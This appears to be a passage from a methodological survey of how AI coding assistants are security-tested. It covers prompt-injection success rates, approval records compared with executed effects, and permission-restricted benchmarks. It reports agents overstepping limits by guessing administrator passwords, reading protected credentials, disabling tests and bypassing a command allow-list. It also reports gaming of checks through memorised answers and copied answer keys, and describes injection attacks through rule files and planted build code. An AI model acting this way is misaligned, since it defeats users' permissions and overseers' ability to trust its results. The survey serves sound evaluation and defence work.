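All nine percentages are correct, and the largest is more than seven times the smallest. The share of attempts that succeed is the best estimate of the chance that one try at a randomly chosen scenario will work. The share of scenarios broken at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, but it rises with the number of runs. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. The last column measures how reliable the working attacks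 are and leaves out everything the product resisted.

Published studies don't always make clear whether a success rate is a share of all attacks or only of those that led the assistant to run a command. Liu and colleagues write that in the TypeScript project 89% of the attacks led the assistant to run some command, and that 83.4% "of these executions" were successful attacks. Their breakdown of outcomes shows that 83.4% of all 314 attacks succeeded, whereas the quoted wording implies about 74%.

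The unit counted in the denominator can also be smaller than an attempt. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts individual checks for harm, and one run may include several. Its test of automatic approval has two tasks and six checks. Five of the checks belong to the same task, so that task has five-sixths of the weight in the reported rate.

Runs that return no answer also make an attack's true success rate less certain. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub once each against five models, with simulated tools. It describes its results as evidence that such attacks are a practical threat, not as a forecast of how often they succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 fell for none of the attacks but returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. Zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7% at the 95% confidence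 level. If only the 21 answered runs count, the limit is 13%.

Suites differ just as much in what they count as a successful attack. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* compares ten earlier suites, six of which checked the state of the machine or its services after the attack. The other four relied on the log of actions, a judging model, or both. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports success rates under two rules. The looser rule requires the assistant's code to import a malicious package, and the stricter one requires the code to run and call it. In one setting, the rate was 20.2% under the looser rule and 11.0% under the stricter one. In another, both rates were 23.6%. The stricter rate also excludes tasks on which the assistant's code fails even without an attack, so the two rates have different denominators.

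An audit can count a late warning as either a pass or a failure. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested whether assistants would install unsafe packages that a project's setup instructions called for. They counted a warning after installation as a failure, which is reasonable here because a package can run code as it installs. In 68 of the 91 runs where an assistant tried to install a misnamed package, it flagged the problem only afterwards.

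The strict rule, which counts every installation as a successful attack, is more debatable for packages with a known vulnerability, because they usually do no harm until a program uses the vulnerable part. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 installed such packages in all 30 runs and then warned the user in 28. The attack success rate is 100% under the strict rule, but 7% if a warned user counts as protected.

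### Repeated runs of one scenario

Ten runs of one scenario share the same project, task and planted text. If the first run succeeds, the second probably will too, so it adds less information than a run of a new scenario would. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike runs of the same scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). In the invented data, ρ is about 0.63 for harm done, so the 100 attempts provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval around the 10% rate widens from roughly 6–17% to 2–34%.

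Repeating an attack on the same product can give the same outcome every time. Bagmar and Saraf ran eight attack variants ten times on each of nine combinations of product and model. In 56 of the 72 groups of ten runs, every run had the same outcome. Repeats show how consistently a product handles one scenario, but new scenarios do more to improve an estimate of how often attacks succeed in general. A commissioned test that recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts would therefore support a weaker claim if it repeated a few scenarios than if it tried 720 different ones.

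### What changes the rate in 2026 products

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on what the user asks the assistant to do. *Beyond the Payload* tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 in 1,920 runs on 20 projects containing planted code meant to steal a secret. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked for the tests to be run, 24.9% when the user asked for the project to be installed and built, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The four tasks had equal weight, so the average was about 23%. For a developer who makes 70% of requests about bugs and 10% about each of the other tasks, the average would be about 15%.

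Some of these attacks didn't need to deceive the model. In a further analysis of the installation task, the attack succeeded in 29.6% of all runs but in only 26.4% of those where the model had read the planted file. The model read the file in 86.4% of runs, so the attack must have succeeded in about half of the runs where the model didn't read it, probably because the build software ran the file by itself. Making the model better at recognising hostile text would not prevent this, but a sandbox might.

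The researchers also gave Codex written security rules. Codex then warned users more often, but the attack success rate did not clearly fall. The researchers explain that the warning often came after the planted code had run.

Bagmar and Saraf found that neither the model nor the harness alone determines the outcome. Opus 4.8 detected an untrusted package source on the local machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the source was on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 detected it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in all 10 in Copilot CLI. They attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before running commands and the second to security instructions in Copilot CLI. However, they changed the whole harness at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either feature. Bagmar gives a Microsoft email address, and Microsoft owns GitHub, but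 the results don't consistently favour Copilot CLI.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* measured the effect of individual settings by running one model, GLM-5.2, in six products and switching one protection on or off at a time, for a total of 2,500 runs. Turning on automatic approval raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. With automatic approval off, a second model answered the approval prompts, so the 29.2% doesn't show how often attacks would succeed if people answered them.

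Settings with similar purposes had very different effects. Restricting file access to permitted paths cut the rate from 100% to zero in Codex CLI, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Lists of permitted commands lowered the rate across the six products from 98.1% to 50.0%. In one run, the model got past such a list by using a permitted program to start a forbidden one.

Blocking the network reduced the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the pass rate for checks on the legitimate work also fell, from 90.9% to 66.4%. A suite that measured only attacks would have missed the second drop. The absolute rates have limited relevance to customers, who would mostly use Claude Code with Anthropic's own models.

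### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All of AIShellJack's planted instructions share one framing, a few lines that give the assistant a reason to comply. Liu and colleagues tested variations of this framing on 20 of the attacks in Cursor. The original succeeded in 15 attacks, a version with part of the framing removed succeeded in none, and a version with the framing in a different position succeeded in 19. The suite therefore covers many kinds of harm but only one main style of persuasion. A developer could train a model to reject that style, bringing the success rate close to zero on all 314 attacks, and still leave the model vulnerable to other styles.

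Training on public material could make a suite stale even if nobody intended it. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, assistants caught obviously misspelt package names in 268 of 270 runs but usually missed untrusted package sources. They suggest that the models' training data included many security advisories about misspelt names and few about sources, though they didn't test this explanation.

An adaptive attacker studies how a product responds and changes the attack. They could still use a suite's fixed attacks, so the suite's success rate is closer to a lower limit on what they could achieve. Bagmar and Saraf cite work by Qu and colleagues in which explicit instructions never succeeded against strong defences, but the same harmful content succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when hidden in documentation that the assistant reused.

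None of these suites measures how far a determined attacker could get. Liu and colleagues used undisguised wording. Bagmar and Saraf's pre-installation check caught 10 of 11 attack types, but they had designed it for those types and leave adaptive attackers to future work. Maloyan and Namiot note that published attacks may be a biased sample, because skilled attackers may never disclose theirs.

*Trojan Horse* (2026) describes software that automatically generates attacks on repositories and was tested on Codex and Claude Code with GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. Such software can keep a library of attacks up to date, but many of the reported rates are based on only 14 to 34 attempts. A test of adaptive attackers would also need a fixed limit on attempts, such as 50 per scenario, and would report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

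### Comparing products, versions and users

Attacks tuned to one product can make a rival look safer. AIShellJack's rule files came from a public collection made for Cursor, and Liu and colleagues tried different framings only on Cursor. This may partly explain Copilot's lower attack success rates. A fairer comparison would put equal effort into tuning attacks for each product, then run both sets on both products.

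Attack suites work better for comparing versions of the same product, because the attacks, projects and success rule can stay the same. If 40 of 200 attacks succeed on the old version and 20 on the new one, the auditor should also report how many results changed in each direction, since 25 attacks may have stopped working while 5 began to work. Those 5 could point to a new flaw that can't be seen from the totals alone.

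Audits that compare models cannot always keep everything else fixed. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark without an attacker, used Claude Code 2.1.206 for three Claude models. That version could not run Opus 5, so the researchers tested Opus 5 on 2.1.220 and recorded the exception. They excluded Opus 5's failed requests on the older version, which could otherwise have been counted as safe behaviour.

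A suite's attack success rate is a poor measure of the risk in ordinary use, because every run contains an attack. The risk per session is the chance that a session contains hostile material multiplied by the chance that the attack then succeeds. If one session in 10,000 contained an attack and 40% of those attacks succeeded, one session in 25,000 would end in harm. Suites estimate only the chance that an attack succeeds, often with approval prompts switched off. The chance of encountering hostile material depends on the user's habits, and would be much higher for someone who opens strangers' projects every day than for someone who works only on an employer's private code.

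## Comparing approval records with what was executed

An attack suite measures harms that its designers chose in advance. In another kind of study, researchers record what a user or an automated policy saw before allowing an action, run the action, and look for effects missing from that record. They don't need an attacker, because ordinary developer tools often do more than the approved command line shows.

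*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) formally defined this comparison and applied it to 111 runs. The paper uses its title term for a failure in which the record correctly identifies the approved command but omits effects of the programs the command triggers. In GhostApproval, by contrast, the prompt named the wrong file.

### From the approval to the trace

The auditor first creates an approval record, which contains the decision and all the information available to the user or policy that made it, including the text of the prompt, the exact tool call and any effects the prompt lists. The auditor then stores the record's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the record. Before they ran anything, Zhang and colleagues also hashed the project files used in their analysis and noted the tool versions and the state of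 the workspace.

Freezing the record keeps hindsight from affecting the comparison. An auditor who has just watched an installation contact a server may decide that the word "install" implied this contact. Under Zhang and colleagues' protocol, researchers can attach evidence from the run to the record afterwards, but they score the record only on what it contained at the time of the decision.

The command then runs while a collector records its effects. The collector must observe these effects independently of the approval record, or the comparison would be circular. Collectors can work at several levels of the system, and what they can observe depends on the level.

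The level closest to the model is a hook, an outside program that the harness runs before each tool call. In *Approval Laundering*, a single-author working draft, Wang (2026) used a hook to log every tool call in Claude Code. A hook log shows what the model requested, but not what a command did after it started. Wang therefore defined what each permission covered and planted a marker that, in most scenarios, only an action beyond that permission would reach. Wang counted a run as a failure of the permission if an action that the harness had not denied reached the marker.

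The scoring rule for such a test also needs checking. Wang's first version did not count a run as a failure if the harness had denied any action in it, even an unrelated one after another action had already reached the marker. Under that rule, one scenario had 16 failures in 20 runs. Wang found the mistake while checking by hand, and the corrected count was 20 in 20.

A collector can also watch system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or make a connection. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, traced system calls for each command and all the processes it started. Most entries in a raw trace are routine, such as the loading of shared libraries. The researchers removed these and summarised the rest, which cut the median trace size from 62.5 to 0.9 kilobytes. An auditor who filters a trace this way should keep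 the original, because the filter could discard something important.

*AgentSight* (2025) describes a collector that runs in the operating system's kernel and needs no changes to the assistant. The collector links the assistant's exchanges with its language model to the system events that follow. Without that link, an auditor would see that a file changed but might have to guess which request led to the change.

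The auditor also has to decide where an action ends. Zhang and colleagues treat an action as over when the command and everything it started have finished or become inactive, or when they reach a request that needs its own approval. If an installation writes ten files and then triggers a second prompt, the ten files belong to the first approval record, and anything that happens after the second prompt is answered belongs to the second record. A command's effects count even if it later fails.

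### Six classes of effect and one condition

To compare a record with a run, the auditor has to describe both in the same vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues use six classes.

| Class | What counts as an effect |
|---|---|
| Process | A program starts |
| File | A file appears, changes or disappears |
| Environment | A setting of the session or of the user's lasting environment changes |
| Network | A program makes a connection |
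| Container | A tool such as Docker builds an image of an isolated system |
| MCP | An MCP server makes a capability available to the assistant, or a call to one of its tools succeeds |

The condition for a complete approval is then:

Eff(τ) ⊆ Rep(p), for every τ in C

Here p is the approval record and Rep(p) is the set of effect classes it lists. C contains every run that the approved command could produce from the frozen starting state, τ is one of those runs, and Eff(τ) is the set of effect classes in it. In words, everything the command does must belong to a class listed in the record. A coverage gap is an observed run with at least one effect class that the record omits.

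A single gap proves that the condition fails for that command and project. If no run shows a gap, the condition could still fail, because a script may behave differently on another day or machine.

A record can also overstate and still meet the condition. One that listed all six classes for every action would never have a gap, but it would be useless to its reader. Any study that reports gaps therefore has to report over-prediction too.

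### Installing Vite

Zhang and colleagues had a coding assistant request permission to install the dependencies of a fixed commit of Vite, a popular build tool for web projects. The approval record gave the exact command but listed only one effect, a process. After approval, the package manager ran the project's post-install script, and a new file appeared in the folder of installed packages. The record omitted this file effect, so it was a coverage gap.

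They then asked how much of the gap better information would have closed, comparing three levels of information: the fields in the record, general knowledge of what such a command does, and the project's own metadata, such as its package list and configuration files. The table shows the Vite installation alongside a second case, in which an assistant used a documentation tool on a remote MCP server.

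| Information available before the run | Vite installation (observed: process, file) | Documentation lookup (observed: MCP, network) |
|---|---|---|
| Record fields | Process; misses file | MCP; misses network |
| Plus knowledge of the command | Process, file, network; over-predicts network | MCP; misses network |
| Plus project metadata | Misses nothing; still over-predicts network | MCP, network; misses nothing |

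Anyone who knows package managers could have predicted the file effect in Vite without looking at the project. The documentation tool required checking a 123-byte configuration file, because an MCP server can run on the user's machine or elsewhere, and general knowledge doesn't settle which. Each case gave the same result in two products, and the four runs covered Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code.

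The project's metadata explains why the Vite installation runs an extra script, but it can't remove the false prediction about the network. In this analysis each level only adds effects to the previous one, so more information can supply missing effects but can't remove wrongly predicted ones.

That prediction may have been correct. For the two Vite runs, Zhang and colleagues list only transcripts and snapshots of one file as evidence, and neither would reliably show a network connection. If the packages came from a cache on the machine, there was no connection and the prediction from general knowledge was wrong. The prediction was right, and the collector missed the connection, if the packages came from the internet. A network log would show which happened.

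The Vite gap doesn't show that the user was misled either, because Zhang and colleagues count only effects recorded in machine-readable form, and most developers know that installing packages writes files. An automatic policy that reads only the machine-readable fields would have no information about those writes. The second level is a better guide than the first to what a person could have known.

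### Identical records, different effects

Wu and colleagues give an example of two projects in which the user asks the assistant to clear out old build files and recompile, and the assistant proposes the same command. In one project, the command deletes build output that the next compilation will recreate. In the other, a build file makes the command delete the source code and the project's history.

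A policy that receives only the command has to treat the two requests alike, so it either allows both or blocks both. Zhang and colleagues prove that randomizing the decision doesn't help, because the policy's accuracy rates on the harmless and destructive requests can't add up to more than 100%. For example, a policy that allows such requests 90% of the time is right in 90% of the harmless cases but only 10% of the destructive ones. A more capable model has the same limit because it receives the same input in both cases. The alternatives are to get more information, refuse both requests, or run both where they can do no damage.

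Wu and colleagues tested how approvers behave under this limit. They wrote 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Approvers that judged the text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither. Claude Code's auto mode blocked few commands in either group. A model that read the whole conversation was stricter, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

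Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container and shows the approver what changed. With that evidence, the same model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of their harmless twins. When the model instead had to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell further than with observed effects, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Wu and colleagues attribute these unnecessary blocks to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. The dangerous and harmless tools had different code, so in many tasks the model had the information to tell them apart but didn't use it well.

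Caper's designers also wrote these tasks, and all the hidden harms were changes to files, which are easy to detect by comparing the disk before and after. On their tasks, harm occurred in 71.6% of cases without an approver and 7.8% with Caper. The advantage was smaller on 682 tasks from another team's benchmark, where harm occurred in 19.7% without an approver and 6.7% with Caper.

Caper makes execution timing harder to measure because the command always runs before the approver decides. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. This resembles the undo buttons that failed in Wiz's audit, except that nothing outside the container can read the changes in the meantime. The design depends on blocking outside connections during the trial run, since restoring a container can't undo a password leak.

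The twins also show a weakness in the six effect classes. A command that deletes build output and one that deletes source code both have the effects {process, file}. A record that stated both classes would satisfy the subset condition in both projects, but the user would still not know which files the command would delete. The classes don't include destinations, file names or degrees of harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that products could add such details without changing the condition, but they measured only the classes without them.

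### Gaps in 111 runs

Zhang and colleagues began with 149 attempts, of which 139 succeeded. After removing repeats of the same task in the same product, they had 111 pairs of an approval record and an observed run. The pairs come from three sources. The last three columns show how many pairs still had a gap at each level of information.

| Source | Pairs | Record fields | Plus command | Plus metadata |
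|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built test cases | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared test cases run in five products | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

Gaps appeared in 40 of the 111 pairs (36%), but that rate depends on which pairs are included. The 40 pairs in the second row were a control, meant to show that the capture method doesn't itself create gaps. Without them, the rate would be 56%. Neither figure estimates how often a developer would encounter a gap.

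The control has no gaps, but it would have had some if Zhang and colleagues had not removed 36 environment labels and four MCP labels from it. The test cases read a planted value from the environment, and some of them printed text that looked like MCP messages. The researchers reasonably decided that reading a value changes nothing and that printed text is not a real MCP exchange.

The 11 public-project runs cover eight cases, which were selected under the protocol from 81 candidates before any of them ran. Each candidate was a place where the project's files showed that a command could trigger further steps, so a high rate of gaps was likely from the start. In the only run without a gap, the assistant never saw the MCP server, and nothing happened.

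General knowledge of the command was enough to fill eight of the ten project gaps. These were installations, builds and container images, all of which normally write files. The other two were the remote documentation lookups. Most of the gaps in the public projects therefore exist because the record omits a command's standard effects, and a product could fix this by listing those effects for each type of command. Hidden behaviour specific to a project was less common in this small sample.

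The purpose-built cases were harder. Knowing the command left 15 gaps, and adding project metadata closed only two of them. The 13 that remained with every level of information all came from these cases, which included editor tasks, nested shell scripts and tests that run code when they load.

Zhang and colleagues call a gap approval laundering only if the evidence includes a completed decision to allow the exact command. The 111 pairs didn't have to meet this standard, so the 40 gaps are not necessarily cases of someone authorising one thing and getting another.

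### Predicting effects before the decision

The comparison so far uses runs whose outcomes were already known, but a product would need to predict the effects before the user decides. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that reads a project's metadata and lists the likely effect classes. They tried a first version on 12 workflows from public projects, studied its errors, and froze an improved version together with its predictions for 18 workflows from 18 new repositories. Half were likely to have extra effects and half were low-risk controls. One workflow failed during setup, leaving 17 to score.

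Recall is the share of observed effects that the prediction included, and precision is the share of predicted effects that occurred. If the Vite observation is complete, predicting {process, file, network} for Vite gives a recall of 2/2 and a precision of 2/3. Averaged over the 17 workflows, recall was 0.926 and precision was 0.941. Predictions from general knowledge of the command alone had the same precision but a recall of 0.770, and they gave exactly the right set of effects for 9 workflows, compared with 13 for the fuller predictions.

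The new prediction always contains the old one, so recall could only rise or stay the same. The fact that precision did not fall is more informative than the higher recall. The sample is also small. With 13 exact matches in 17, the 95% confidence interval for the exact-match rate runs from about 53% to 90%.

Adding predicted effects to the approval records reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3 across the 17 workflows. All seven recovered effects were in the workflows chosen for their extra effects, while the low-risk controls had two missing effects both before and after. The three effects still missing were all file effects, and recall rose to 1 in a later analysis that ignored cache files written by the JavaScript engine. Those misses are probably harmless, but a missed change to a login script would also be counted as a missing file effect.

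Relying on metadata can lead to unnecessary prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested a policy that triggers a prompt for a further decision whenever the metadata suggests extra steps, extra effects or a reason for caution. It triggered prompts in 17 of 18 workflows, including eight of the nine low-risk controls. Seventeen of the workflows ran, and in nine of these the policy triggered a prompt even though the run had no effects beyond those that a record based on the command alone would have listed. Low-risk actions are probably more common in daily use than in this sample, so the share of unnecessary prompts could be higher.

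Besides using the predictions in the policy, a product could show them in prompts it already displays, which would add no interruptions. Zhang and colleagues tested the connection to a real product once, with a hook in Claude Code 2.1.205. The hook requested a decision, but nobody was in the session to answer, so the harness denied the command and left the files unchanged. This shows that the connection works, but there was no user to read the predicted effects.

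### Effects the collectors cannot see

An effect that no collector records can't appear as a gap. In the test on 17 workflows, the file class covered files that a run created, changed or deleted, but not files it only read. If a script had read a private key and stopped, the collector would have recorded no file effect. If the script had then sent the key over the network, the collector would have recorded a network effect, the same label as an ordinary download. The test did not measure changes to the environment.

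Wu and colleagues' traces capture some of this, because system calls include reads. Their summaries list reads of password files and private keys even if nothing happens afterwards. But a trace covers one run in one sandbox, and a program may behave differently when it detects the sandbox or a certain date arrives. None of their tasks included an attacker who tried this.

A trace can miss effects that occur on another machine or after tracing ends. A collector on the user's computer can record that a remote MCP server answered, but not what the server did with the request. An installation can also add a script that runs at the next commit. The trace of the installation shows the new file but not what the script later does, and the approval record for the commit may not mention the script.

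Zhang and colleagues had a second program work out the effects again from 109 saved pieces of evidence, and its results matched the first program's on all 17 workflows. This shows that they applied their scoring rules consistently, but the check would miss any effect that left no trace in the evidence. They have not published the evidence or the log of runs, so outsiders can't yet check for missed effects.

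### When the project changes after approval

Freezing the record is not enough if the project can change between the approval and the run. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies approvals attached to one file, such as a list of deployment steps. The run also reads other files, and editing one of them can change what happens without changing the approved file.

Hossen traced these other files in 20 public repositories and searched up to 500 recent commits in each. Of 542 commits that changed a file the run reads, 296 (54.6%) did not change the approved file. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. The study counted any change to a file, including edits that would not affect the run, so the figures measure how often a check on the approved file alone could miss a change to another file, not how often it would miss a change in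 what the run does.

An approval can instead cover every file the run reads. In these repositories, a standing approval of this kind would have lapsed on about one commit in ten. But someone has to list these files, and the coding assistant is an obvious candidate. Hossen asked Codex CLI and Claude Code to list them for four tasks. In 59 of 62 runs, the assistant's list included every file it should have.

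In two of the three failures, both serious, Claude Code was preparing an approval for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud services from text files, and its list left out all 42 Terraform files. The written summaries with the lists correctly mentioned Terraform, so a reviewer reading either one would have had no reason to suspect that the approval did not cover the files that mattered. Sixteen runs of this task produced five different lists, so an auditor would have learned little from a single run. Hossen recommends that the harness compute the fingerprint itself and treat the assistant's list only as a proposal, to be checked against independent evidence such as the input files that the deployment tool reports.

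*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) goes further by tying an approval to specific changes, a specific starting state and a single use. If a user approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer authorises the payment. The comparison afterwards covers exact targets and values, so it is more precise than one based on six classes. The experiments relied on specifications written by hand for each task, which is practical for an invoice but much harder for an installation that writes thousands of files.

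### Contamination of the test environment

Extra material in the model's context is another threat to these comparisons. Wang's study has 138 valid traces from seven scenarios, with 19 or 20 runs of each, all on Claude Code 2.1.197. Wang reports that every session began with instructions from plugins installed on the test machine and a summary of an earlier session, so the model received more than the prompt printed in the paper.

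The plugins' instructions might make the model more or less cautious in every run, which would shift all the rates. The summaries might also carry information from one run to the next, so the runs would no longer be independent. In a follow-up of six runs, five began with a summary of the previous run. One model's output identified part of its context as coming from a summary and not from the user.

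Such dependence lowers the effective number of attempts, as repeating one attack scenario in a suite does. If 20 independent runs all fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate starts at 84%. If the runs influenced one another so much that they were worth only five independent ones, it would start at 57%.

Some of Wang's findings depend less than others on the machine Wang used. The earlier conversation plays no part when the harness compares a command with an allow rule, and the same command should get the same result on a clean machine. But anything in the model's context can affect which command it chooses. Most scenarios involve both steps, so the published rates can't be cleanly separated into the effects of Claude Code and those of Wang's machine.

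Hossen found a more direct leak in two runs, where Codex opened an earlier draft of the correct answers in a folder above the test workspace and copied the list. Hossen could identify these runs because the draft differed from the final answers, and excluded both. If the folder had held the final version, the copied lists would have counted as exact matches.

Wang calls for a replication in a clean environment. Each run would start from the same disk image, with a new user account, no plugins or summaries, and only the system settings the scenario needs. The auditor would save the full text the model received at the start and confirm that it was identical across runs of a scenario. To test whether the contamination affected the results, the auditor would alternate clean runs with runs that include the original plugins and summaries. Similar rates in both sets of runs would support the published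 figures, while a clear difference would mean that the figures reflect the setup of one researcher's computer.

The rate measured on a clean machine is the right starting point because other teams can reproduce it. Typical machines differ, since many developers use plugins and keep summaries of their sessions. An auditor can then add one plugin at a time and measure how each changes the result.

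## Controlled tests without an attacker

A coding assistant can cause harm while trying to do what the user asked. It might disable a failing test, use a colleague's login or claim that a failed repair worked. Researchers can study such behaviour by giving the assistant an ordinary task with an obstacle, such as a locked file or a blocked website. They record whether the assistant respects the limit and whether it then reports truthfully what it did. The project contains no instructions to misbehave, so prompt injection can't explain a violation, and the remaining explanations are mostly mistakes and overreach.

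### Permission Denied: ordinary tasks under enforced rules

*Permission Denied* measures how well assistants work under restrictions common in large organisations. The study uses the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public collection of command-line problems. Researchers at the company Accomplish AI, which also funded the study, ran each task at three levels of restriction.

At the open level, the assistant has administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable file system. At the middle level, it runs as an ordinary user. At the strict level, it still runs as an ordinary user, but it can write only in its workspace and a few temporary and cache folders, and it can reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains and its maker's service.

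The operating system enforces these rules on every process the assistant starts. Nobody tells the assistant about them, so it discovers a limit only when an operation fails with an ordinary error. Before each run, automatic checks confirm that forbidden operations and several ways around the rules fail, and that permitted operations still work. If a check fails, the researchers discard the attempt and start again on a fresh machine.

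The study tested twelve models three times per task at each level, for a total of 9,612 runs. The GPT-5.6 models ran in Codex CLI 0.142.5, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build 0.2.87, and three of the four Claude models in Claude Code 2.1.206. The other four models ran in the Terminus-2 harness. Each task came with a program that checked whether the assistant had solved it.

| Model | Solved, open level | Solved, strict level | Rank, open to strict | Rise in cost |
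|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | 1 to 2 | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 2 to 1 | 167% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | 3= to 3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 63.3% | 3= to 5= | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | 5 to 4 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | 6 to 5= | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 7= to 8 | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 7= to 7 | 31% |
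| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | 9 to 9 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | 10 to 10 | 16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 11 to 11 | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 40.4% | 12 to 12 | 34% |

Every model solved fewer tasks at the strict level and cost more to run. On the 82 tasks still solvable under the strict rules, the assistants gave up early in only 2.7% of runs, up from 2.4%. Most of the additional failures were runs that used up their time or finished with a wrong solution.

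The strict column counts only tasks solved within the rules, because the operating system blocks everything else. Grok succeeded in 200 of 267 runs and Sol in 198, which is no evidence that Grok is better. The comparison between Terra and Fable 5 is more informative, because they tied at the open level but Fable 5 was 4.5 points ahead at the strict level, at about twelve times Terra's cost. A company that enforces such rules would miss this difference if it looked only at the open ranking. Even this gap is uncertain, with three runs per task and no confidence intervals.

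### Blocked attempts and violations

*Permission Denied* grades the severity of the rules, not the assistants' compliance with them, so its strict ranking doesn't show which assistants would have broken the rules if they could. It counts blocked actions separately from success, using a program that isn't given information about whether the assistant solved the task. Of the 2,051 strict runs with complete records, 675 (33%) had at least one blocked action.

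A blocked action is weak evidence of misconduct, because the assistant didn't know about the rule until it ran into it. Repeated attempts might be stronger evidence, and runs that reached the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. But the records don't show whether the assistant deliberately tried again or a package installer retried automatically.

A test can measure violations only if it leaves the forbidden action possible. *SNARE* (2026) does this and, for each run, independently judges whether the assistant solved the task and whether it overstepped. Both judgments are based on the trace, so the model's stated intentions don't count. In one run, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 opened a settings file outside the task's scope and copied a database address from it into the file it was writing.

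The two verdicts can rank assistants differently. Suppose assistant A solves 80 of 100 tasks but oversteps in 25 of those, while assistant B solves 72 and oversteps in 4 of those. A solves more tasks overall, but B solves more within the rules, 68 to 55.

Strict rules can also expose faults in the checks for success. Seven of the 89 tasks in *Permission Denied* became impossible because they required a forbidden action. In another task, the checking program searched for the finished software only where an administrator would install it. Extending the search to the assistant's workspace raised the task's success rate at the strict level from 0% to 80.6%. The table above uses the original checks and includes the impossible tasks, so it overstates the losses.

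One check had the opposite fault. The task was to report the number of tokens in a dataset that the strict rules made unreachable, yet 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number, which the models may have memorised. The program checked only whether the number was in the answer file, so a pass was no evidence that the assistant had counted the tokens.

### A result belongs to a model and its harness

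Claude Code 2.1.206 couldn't run Claude Opus 5, so the researchers tested only that model on version 2.1.220. It solved 65.2% of tasks at the strict level, compared with 63.3% for Opus 4.8. The model and the Claude Code version both changed, so either or both could account for the 1.9-point difference. To separate their effects, the researchers would also have to run Opus 4.8 on 2.1.220.

Two other models ran in both the Codex and Grok Build harnesses. At the open level, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of tasks in Codex but 34.5% in Grok Build. Grok 4.5 solved 82.0% in Grok Build and 76.8% in Codex.

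Luna's drop may be unusual. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun. However, the harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. Liu and Han measured tasks solved, token use and cost, but not safety, where the harness probably matters more because it enforces the permissions. Reruns like theirs would still help an auditor decide whether a difference between two versions is larger than ordinary variation.

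Results listed under one model's name can include answers from another. In *Permission Denied*, Anthropic's safety classifiers diverted some requests meant for Claude Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of them. The researchers kept this arrangement because customers would get it too, so the Fable 5 results describe a service that combines two models.

### When the assistant could get past the limit

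*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 102 software-repair tasks with added obstacles. In one task, the source folder belongs to the administrator and the assistant can't write to it. The assistant should establish the cause, then stop and report that it needs help. For each such obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what evidence would show that only outside help could solve the problem. A program then marked the step in each run at which the assistant had gathered that evidence.

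When an obstacle needed outside help, the assistants had enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs reached the 80-step limit. In 3.9% of runs, the assistant made at least one unsafe request after it had the evidence, such as guessing an administrator password, reading protected credentials or disabling a test. Chen and colleagues detected no unsafe requests before that point. This timing suggests overreach more than an honest mistake, because the assistant had already seen that the permitted routes were closed.

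The share of runs with an unsafe request varied widely between models and was highest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 18.0%. The overall rate fell from 3.9% to 0.7% when the researchers gave the assistants a tool for asking a human for help and told them when to use it. The change had a small drawback, since in ten runs the assistants asked for help with a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry. The count covers only five types of unsafe request, so it could miss other violations.

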